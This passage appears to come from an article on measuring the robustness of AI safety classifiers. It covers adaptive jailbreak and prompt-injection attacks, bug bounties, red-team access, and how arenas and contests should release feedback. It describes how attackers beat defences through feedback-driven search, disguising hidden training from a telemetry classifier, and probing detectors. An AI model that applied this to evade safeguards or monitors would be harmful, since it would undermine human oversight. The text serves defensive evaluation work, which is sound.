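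The principle still allows an operator to keep a classifier's design secret. Suppose a classifier lets through 2% of payloads from attackers who know its design and 0.1% from those who don't. Secrecy gives the operator extra protection, but any safety claim should be based on the 2% rate. A former employee may talk, somebody may steal the files, or an attacker may work out enough of the rule from the classifier's verdicts. A claim based on the 0.1% rate would then be false, and the operator might not find out for months.

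### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse.) The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers usually test such defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that has a small computing budget and is not adapted to the defence.

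For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it far more computing power. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add reminders to the model's instructions, but an automated search that revised its own payloads succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online contest, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against one of these two defences and 178 against the other. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to rule out any that only exploited the scoring.

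The successful attackers had feedback, a record of earlier attempts and a large budget. Seeing the model's internals was not essential. The automated search did not need gradients, and Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. An attacker who writes each payload without a record of earlier attempts is more like a fixed list of attacks than like these attackers, so a very low success rate against such an attacker is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

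The study does not show how much each advantage contributed, because the attackers gained several at once. OpenAI's test of GPT-Red had a similar limitation, since access to the defender also gave the attacker extra tries. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it was. They also tested the defences one at a time, while a commercial service may combine several and ban accounts that trigger them.

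### A classifier whose internals the attacker could read

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), a study from a different field, reports separate results for attackers who could see inside the classifier it tests. The study considers how a regulator could enforce a limit on AI training. The classifier takes nine readings from a computer chip every second, such as temperature and power use, and decides whether the chip is training a model. The attacker tries to disguise training as other work.

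In each of five rounds, the researchers designed new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses and then retrained the classifier. It detected every disguise it had trained on, so holding out one family of disguises at a time gives more useful figures. Each range below runs from the disguise the classifier detected least often to the one it detected most often.

| Round | Could the attacker see the classifier's internals? | Detected by the classifier from before the round | Detected by the retrained classifier, with that disguise held out |
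|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | No | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | No | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | No | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Yes | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Results up to the fourth round suggested that new disguises almost never worked. In the fifth round, the attacker could read the same classifier, and the best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. The earlier results were correct for attackers without that access, but they could not be used to predict what would happen if the classifier leaked.

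The fifth round also shows that an operator who learns of a leak can recover part of the lost protection by retraining, provided it has examples of the new attacks. Some disguises designed against the old classifier still escaped the new one between 13% and 57% of the time, so knowledge of the old classifier apparently remained useful. But the worst of them escaped much less often than before.

The fifth round introduced new kinds of disguise as well as a change in access. Rahman and Tajdari designed both the disguises and the classifier, so even their early attackers probably knew more than a stranger would. They regard the fifth round as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. Whether a safety claim should cover that case depends on how likely the theft is and how much harm it would cause.

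### What the US and UK institutes received

Some developers now give trusted testers far more than an outsider would have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its safeguards against biological misuse by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in May 2025. The testers received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- versions of the models with certain guardrails removed
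- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for harm.

OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its defences between rounds of testing. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to train the classifiers further, while others concerned ordinary configuration errors that let harmful material pass unchecked.

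Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, similar access to the classifiers that guard its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers saw the classifiers' scores directly, along with design details and a record of known vulnerabilities. The company says this helped them focus on promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". One attack they developed led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness.

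The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that this helped the Institute's evaluations. But the companies were reporting on their own products, and neither describes a second team that tested the same safeguards with an outsider's access. Their accounts are good evidence that well-informed testers found real faults, but weaker evidence that isolated testers would have missed them.

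OpenAI's account also supports the case for restricted tests. OpenAI had disabled the system that bans suspicious users, and it acknowledges that real attackers would not have had these conditions. Towards the end of testing, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different harmful requests. But developing one required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that an ordinary attacker would probably be noticed and banned before finishing.

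That inference is reasonable for an attacker who develops an attack on one account, but less so for one who spreads the work over many accounts, or who gets a finished jailbreak from somebody else and needs no trial and error.

CAISI's test of another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Agent, shows that testers who stop early can underestimate how serious a flaw is. After using early access to learn how the system was built, CAISI examined the released version and found two security flaws. At first it thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting them. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a prompt-injection attack, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

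### What participants in Anthropic's bug bounty knew

In a bug bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited outsiders to break a prototype of its classifiers for a reward. These classifiers screen both a model's input and its output, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden queries and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that obtained detailed answers to all ten. Participants could use any technique. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded.

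Anthropic's announcement of this result does not specify how much the failed attackers knew about the classifiers' design. The prototype also refused too many harmless queries and was expensive to run, so its resistance is not a good guide to how a practical product would do.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved version for a week. It had already published a description of the method, so these attackers could read how the classifiers worked in general. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough to count. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations.

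If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have reported no successes against the same classifiers. The company notes two ways the test was easier than a real attack. A criminal would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked, while participants could ask the grader. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in practice it could investigate repeated attempts and update them.

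Later bounties give attackers more help but restrict them from passing it on. In May 2025, Anthropic gave invited participants access to unreleased classifiers and promised them detailed instructions and feedback (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a continuing scheme that pays up to $35,000. Participants get free access to the current model and classifiers, along with a set of harmful biological questions. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions, details of the classifiers and any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic is using secrecy as a layer of defence here, since it lets selected attackers learn more while trying to stop others from benefiting.

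For the next generation of these classifiers, Anthropic reports that 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts revealed one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. These totals measure how hard people tried. They don't mean that the next attacker's chance of success is 1 in 198,000, because human attackers do not choose their attempts at random. One person may submit hundreds of variations on an idea that cannot work, and another may need only a few tries with a better one.

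### What zero successes in 1,000 attacks means

A random sample of attacks does allow such a calculation. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models for the research non-profit FAR.AI. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote a program that combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, which they ran against every model. Each attack was a template that could take different harmful requests.

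The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains, such as explosives and cyberattacks. An attack that worked on at least half of the eight went on to 24 more, and one that worked on at least half of those went on to the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

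Finding none in 1,000 does not mean that none exist. Suppose a share p of all the attacks the program could generate are universal jailbreaks against a given model. As with independent attempts, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

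If the true share were any higher, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one universal jailbreak more than 95% of the time. The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n random trials without a success.

A share of 0.3% can still be a large number of attacks. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, though this only illustrates the scale because the program did not draw from them evenly. The bound is also looser for any particular kind of attack. The program spread its 1,000 attacks over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 for each, and zero in 43 gives an upper bound of about 7%.

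More importantly, the 0.3% applies only to attacks generated in the same way. Timm and colleagues also tested 500 attacks that an experienced red-teamer built from the same techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of these were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were universal, compared with 1.8%. The red-teamer found no universal jailbreak against the other two models, which is further evidence in their favour. But the rule of three does not apply to that result, because one person chose the 500 attacks rather than sampling them at random.

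Scoring errors also affect the results. Compared with human reviewers, the automatic scorer missed 23.6% of successful attempts and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those rates applied evenly, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would be scored as working on about 58%. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at the 75% threshold. The missed successes all came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers found no successful attacks in 200 responses from older Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the scorer's rate of missed successes on those models is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect how the models compare with each other.

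The test also excluded every method that revises an attack after seeing the target's response, so the random attacks came from something very close to an attacker with no payload history. The bound does not cover an attacker who adapts, because each new payload depends on what has already worked. The automated attack that AISI described in 2026, which succeeded with one bit per query, is one of the excluded methods.

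The results offer some support for using restricted tests to compare defences. The red-teamer's attacks on Grok and Gemini worked best in nearly the same domains as the random attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the five domains. Random attacks seem to have located these two models' weak points correctly but greatly understated how far a skilled person could exploit them. This comparison was not possible for the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

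Timm and colleagues also express the bound as a cost. They are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists among such attacks, someone using their tools and random search would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The corresponding estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that the $14,200 figure is "not a certificate of safety" and assumes a low-effort attacker.

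### What a report should state

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. A report should at least give the attacker's access, feedback, payload history, query budget and effort. The table covers these items for FAR.AI's random attacks and Anthropic's public demonstration.

| Item | FAR.AI's random attacks | Anthropic's demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
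| Access | The models' public programming interfaces | A guarded model, eight questions and a published description of the method |
| Feedback | None used to improve an attack | The model's answers and an automatic grade |
| Payload history | None used | Participants could keep their own records |
| Query budget | 1,000 attacks per model, each tried first on 40 requests | Seven days, with over 300,000 conversations in total |
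| Effort | Automatic combination of known techniques | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, and prizes announced during the test |

Some of these items need more than a short entry. "Black-box access" leaves out whether the attackers had read a paper about the defence. The entry for a query budget should include whether it applies to each person, each account or the whole test, since several attackers can pool what they learn. Effort includes the attackers' skill and why they stopped, because a team that ran out of ideas after a month provides different evidence from one whose contract ended after a week.

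The report should also define success and give the judge's error rate. Anthropic's first bounty required answers to all ten queries, while FAR.AI required answers to 75% of the requests in one domain, so "no universal jailbreak" means different things in the two tests. With these details, FAR.AI's finding for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could read: "We tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and never revised an attack after a refusal. The scorer counted none as working on 75% of the requests in any domain. With 95% confidence, it would count fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks as reaching that threshold."

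## How a referee can keep the full record and release part of it

To report all of this, a referee needs a complete record of the test. Neither side has to see that record while the test runs, and the referee can decide separately what to give each of them and when. ACEA, an arena built by Shen and colleagues, shows how this works in software. The attacker and the defender run as separate services, and a central program passes messages among the two sides, the target and a judge. Neither side has to reveal its code or weights to take part.

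### What each side receives in ACEA

| Recipient | What it receives in each round | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hints and, optionally, a description of the target and the earlier turns | A payload, the type of attack and a confidence value |
| Defender, before the target answers | The payload, hints and, optionally, the earlier turns | A verdict with a reason and a confidence value, and optionally a rewritten payload |
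| Defender, after the target answers (optional) | The target's answer, hints and, optionally, the earlier turns and its own verdict and reason | The answer to deliver, and whether and why it changed anything |
| Judge | The payload, the verdict, and the answer before and after any filtering | Scores, a grade and a one-sentence explanation |

Each request to the attacker or defender also includes the round number and a contest identifier. The defender sends its verdict, reason and confidence value to the central program, which keeps them in the record. The attacker's requests have no separate field for these, so the attacker sees them only if the hints or earlier turns include them.

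### Scoring attacks that the defender blocks

If a referee records only verdicts, a weak payload and a dangerous one look the same once the defender has blocked them. ACEA therefore still sends blocked payloads to the target. The judge scores the target's answer, but the program does not deliver it.

Each side then gets a score between 0 and 1. The attacker's score measures the harm in the target's original answer, and the defender's score measures how much of that harm the defender removed. Suppose the target's answer to a blocked payload rates 0.8 for harm. The attacker gets credit for a strong attack even though it failed, and the defender gets credit for preventing serious harm. If the answer rates only 0.1, the defender has blocked a payload that would have done little damage.

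Some harms are hard for a judge to verify. For example, a model may invent an account number that looks real. Shen and colleagues give the target a set of made-up secrets, so the judge can check whether an answer contains one of them.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much a record of verdicts can leave out. It describes a two-phase contest in which 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated AI assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user had not requested. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even when a detector had flagged the email. In the first phase, detectors flagged about 183,000 emails, and 34,000 of these (19%) made the assistant call its email tool. Of the 180,000 unflagged emails, only 7,200 (4%) did. The more effective emails seem to have been easier to detect, although the unflagged group also includes harmless emails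 that participants sent to see how the defences would react.

Shen and colleagues warn that scoring undelivered answers may overstate the risk in a real service, where nobody would have received them. The method also fails when the defender rewrites a payload instead of blocking it, because the target then answers only the rewritten version and the record does not show what the original would have achieved.

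### Whether the defender or the target stopped the attack

When an attack fails, the target may have refused without any help from the defender. ACEA therefore records which of four things ended the round:

- the defender blocked the payload
- the defender changed the target's answer
- the target refused unaided
- the attack succeeded.

The program calculates two rates from this record. The defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing. The attributed defence rate counts only the rounds in which the defender blocked the payload or filtered the answer.

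The defence rate and the attributed rate can differ completely. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defender had a defence rate of 1.000 and an attributed rate of 0.000, because it blocked nothing and the target refused all 30 times. A second run with a different target gave the same result. In a run of six rounds, another group's defender blocked every payload, and both rates were 1.000.

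The attributed rate can still overstate a defender's performance, because it counts a blocked payload even if the target would have refused it. A referee can correct for this by checking the undelivered answer. Neither rate counts needless refusals, so the referee also needs to send harmless requests. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) report in *Adaptive Adversaries* that, in a competition with 20 submitted defenders, the median team's defender helpfully answered 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first attempt.

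### Why the target and the number of runs matter

Shen and colleagues ran one attacker for 30 rounds against several combinations of defender and target. Their weakest defender asks a small model a single yes-or-no question about each payload. With that defender, the attacker never succeeded against one target, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, but succeeded in 70% of rounds against the much smaller Ministral 3B.

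A better defender made a difference only where attacks could work. When the researchers put a three-stage classifier using the same small model in front of Ministral 3B, the attack success rate fell from 0.700 to 0.000. On the other target, the rate was 0.000 with either defender, so a referee who tested only that target would have found no difference between them.

Single runs are also unreliable. Three runs of the weakest defender with GPT-4o as the target gave success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200, an average of 0.133. If every round independently had that chance of success, a 30-round run would have no successes only 1.4% of the time. The rounds within a run are therefore probably not independent, perhaps because the attacker settles on one strategy. If so, several separate runs are more informative than one long run.

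A referee that stores every message can still omit important information. ACEA did not record which model served as the target. Shen and colleagues later inferred it by matching request logs to the times of the runs, but for two of the four targets they had evidence from only one run. They cannot identify the judge's model.

### What a hint can disclose

ACEA does not isolate the two sides strictly, because its optional hints carry information from one round to the next. The judge can attach a hint for each side to its decision. If a side fails a round without receiving one, a separate program can write a hint in three stages:

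1. It summarises recent payloads, verdicts and scores, and asks a language model to suggest one better strategy.
2. It searches earlier contests for strategies that worked or failed for the same team.
3. Over many contests, it revises the instructions it gives the language model, depending on which versions led to improvement.

A participant's program can ignore the hints. If it reads them, it can adapt from round to round without storing anything itself, because the arena keeps the history. The main experiment had hints turned on, so its success rates do not apply to an attacker without a history. The researchers cleared the attacker's stored strategies before each new pairing so that it could not carry lessons from one opponent to the next.

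Suppose an attacker poses as an auditor and asks for an account number. The defender blocks the payload, but the target's undelivered answer contains the number. A judge who sees all this could tell the attacker, "The target would have complied, so keep the request but drop the auditor." The attacker would then know that the defender blocked the payload, that the auditor pose was probably the reason, and that the target would have complied. An outsider attacking a real service would see only a refusal. A hint to the defender can reveal just as much if it describes the attacker's recent tactics.

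Limiting what free text reveals is hard. A 50-word hint drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could in principle carry about 500 bits, compared with one bit for a verdict. Real hints would carry much less, but a referee can't easily measure how much.

A fixed list of hints puts a known limit on how much each hint can reveal. The attacker supplied with ACEA builds each payload from a technique, a context and a form of pressure, such as a deadline. If a hint could only identify which of these three to change, it would carry at most log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, but the attacker would lose the advice on what to try instead. If only one of ten possible techniques works, a hint that names it saves the attacker from searching, while a hint only to change the technique leaves nine to try, and finding the right one takes five attempts on average.

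The referee could also base the attacker's hints only on what an outsider would see. That would keep the undelivered answers secret, but an attacker whose payloads were all blocked would have almost nothing to learn from. Shen and colleagues score the undelivered answers partly so that such an attacker can improve.

### How much each side's memory changes the result

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of giving each side a record of earlier rounds. In their tests, one language model attacks another that is carrying out a task, such as reviewing papers or answering support tickets. The model under attack is also the defender. The attacker normally sees its earlier inputs, the defender's responses and the scorer's feedback, while the defender starts each attempt afresh, like a chatbot in a new session.

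On three tasks, an attacker with a record of its earlier attempts and the responses to them succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Without the record, it succeeded in none, with the same limit of 15 attempts. This fits OpenAI's finding that sequential attackers did better than independent ones. In both cases, the record contained full responses, not just verdicts.

Memory also helped the defender. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of 54 contests when the defender started afresh and in 31.5% when it remembered the earlier rounds. When Jain and colleagues also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with a memory, the rate fell to 14.8%. These figures cover a few selected tasks, but they differ enough that a referee should report what each side remembered alongside the success rate.

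### Releasing information by phase in three contests

A referee can also change the rules during a contest, for example by letting attackers practise freely and then restricting them when scoring starts. Three contests did this in different ways.

| Contest | Before scoring | During scoring | Between phases or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova AI Challenge | From the second tournament, attackers had 200 practice conversations per opponent | Both sides saw the current conversation, but not who the opponent was | Teams received annotated data to improve their systems |
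| SaTML 2024 | Defenders could inspect each step of their own defence. Attackers could chat freely with the finished defences, which held random secrets | Attackers saw filtered replies and learned whether each of up to ten guesses was right | The organisers published all the chats, with the replies before and after filtering |
| LLMail-Inject | Attackers learned how each defence worked and what counted as success | Attackers saw up to five yes-or-no results per email, but not the assistant's reply | The organisers used first-phase emails to strengthen the defences, and later published every submission |

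Releasing data between rounds lets both sides improve without watching each other continuously. Sahai and colleagues describe a feed of annotated data for this purpose in the Amazon challenge. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026), which appears to cover the same contest, explains that the organisers labelled each conversation as a success or a failure and used the labels to rank attackers and defenders. The record was also useful outside the contest, as fine-tuning an open model on the 19,683 conversations improved its secure code generation by 18% on one benchmark and its result on a separate cybersecurity benchmark, CyberSecEval-MITRE, by 29%.

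In the SaTML contest, a team's base score for extracting a secret started at 1,050 points and fell by 50 for each chat with the defence, reaching zero after 21 chats. The organisers also limited guesses to ten, but this limit partly failed. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* reports that some defences replied differently when the true secret appeared in the output. Teams could therefore check a guess without using one of their ten.

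Hiding the defences' designs protected them less than one might expect. Attackers often assumed that other teams had built defences like their own, and were usually right. The most successful attackers worked out exactly how the filters operated. By the end, each of the 44 defences had been broken by at least one team.

LLMail-Inject disclosed more about the defences and less about the assistant's behaviour. It withheld the assistant's instructions, the exact name of its email tool and its replies. But for every email, it told attackers separately whether the detector had flagged it, whether the assistant had called the tool, and whether the recipient and content were correct. For emails that always reached the assistant, these results had ten possible combinations, which carry at most 3.3 bits. An attacker could therefore find a message that worked and then try to disguise it from the detector.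 With only one overall result, the attacker would not have known whether the message or the disguise had failed.

Before the second phase, the organisers added a blocklist based on first-phase emails and updated the other defences. No participant then got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot tell how much the information from the first phase contributed.

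### Bank tests in which the defenders do not know they are being tested

European banks undergo tests that their defenders aren't told about until the end. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how a red team should attack a financial firm's live systems, using intelligence about real attackers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to undergo such tests, known as threat-led penetration tests.

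A small control team inside the bank manages the test, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page, so its job is much like a referee's. The bank's other security staff, the blue team, do not learn about the test until the active phase is over, so as far as they know, any alert could be a real attack.

Information then moves in a set order:

1. The red team writes its report.
2. The blue team receives at least a draft of that report and writes its own.
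3. Both sides replay the attack together, using the two reports.
4. They then work together on the defences, an exercise known as purple teaming. It can include scenarios that the red team did not use in the test.

TIBER-EU now requires more sharing than it used to. The ECB's older *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* made the replay compulsory but only "highly recommended" purple teaming afterwards. The security company NVISO's *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025) notes that purple teaming is now compulsory and must take place within ten weeks of the end of the active test. The two sides can also work together in a limited way during the test, but only in very specific circumstances and with the test manager's agreement.

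The second step makes it harder to tell what the defenders noticed by themselves. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) has the blue team write its report after reading at least a draft of the red team's, so the blue team's report is not an independent account. Time-stamped alerts and messages are better evidence, and a referee could ask the defenders to hand these over before showing them anything.

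Surprise matters here because the test covers people. Staff who review suspicious accounts may pay closer attention if they know a test is under way, while a classifier's output is the same whether or not the test is announced. An AI company that wants to test its staff as well as its classifier would therefore have a reason to copy the banks' rule. It would also need a control team that can stop the test if the staff start treating it as a real emergency.

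### Coarser, delayed, capped and post-test feedback

A referee can limit feedback by making it coarser, delaying it, capping it or withholding it until the test is over. These limits protect different things, and a referee can combine them.

Coarser feedback protects the classifier's rule, but what the referee reports matters more than how many things are reported. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, slightly under 1% of the 371,000 submissions succeeded completely. If the attackers had learned only about overall success, each answer would have carried about 0.07 bits on average. The detector flagged about half of the emails, so its verdict carried almost a full bit. A referee who wants to keep a detector secret could therefore report overall success and withhold the detector's verdict. However, attackers would then learn slowly and might give up on an approach that needed only a small change.

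With delayed feedback, the attacker eventually gets the same answers but cannot use each one to choose the next payload. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible cut-offs, 30 payloads submitted together would still leave up to 33 possibilities, while ten submitted one at a time are enough to find the cut-off. Delay protects less if the attacker can submit many batches, and it makes the test take longer. It also makes a test of a public product less realistic, since a real attacker gets an answer almost at once. Known flaws stay unfixed while the defender's builders wait for the results.

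A referee can cap payloads or informative answers. The Ladder limits informative answers by withholding small changes in a score. With either cap, the referee may stop before the attacker finds a serious weakness. In Jain and colleagues' main test, attackers succeeded in at most 1% of contests when only the first round counted. With up to 15 rounds, they succeeded in 8% to 17%, depending on the defender, and the rate was still rising at round 15.

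The same cap can also cut off more attacks against one defence than against another. The LLMail-Inject teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as a detector. The counts varied widely, but a cap of 200 would probably have hidden more of the language model's failures than the classifier's.

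If the referee gives feedback only after the test, the attacks stay unseen during it and the defenders behave naturally. The builders then get the details they need for repairs without affecting the result. But once they have studied the attacks, the same attacks no longer provide a fair test. Some platforms accept this limitation from the start. The one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) continuously adds attackers' submissions to open benchmarks and live leaderboards, which helps developers find weaknesses quickly.

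Publishing the record to everybody carries a further risk, because old attacks may work on other systems. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest on models that had not taken part, and the emails succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and about 23% against GPT-5. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs, which worked again in 67% of trials against the original defender but in only 12% against other models. Since the original defender was the most exposed in those tests, a referee can reduce the risk by giving its builders time to repair the flaws before publication.

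The attacker and the defender do not need the same limits on what they see. For a classifier that will guard a public product, the referee could let the attacker keep notes and see the target's delivered answers immediately, as an outsider would. The referee would withhold scores, reasons and undelivered answers from the attacker. The defender could receive nothing until the evaluation ends, and then get the full logs from some of the attack sources. The referee would keep the remaining sources secret to test the repaired classifier.
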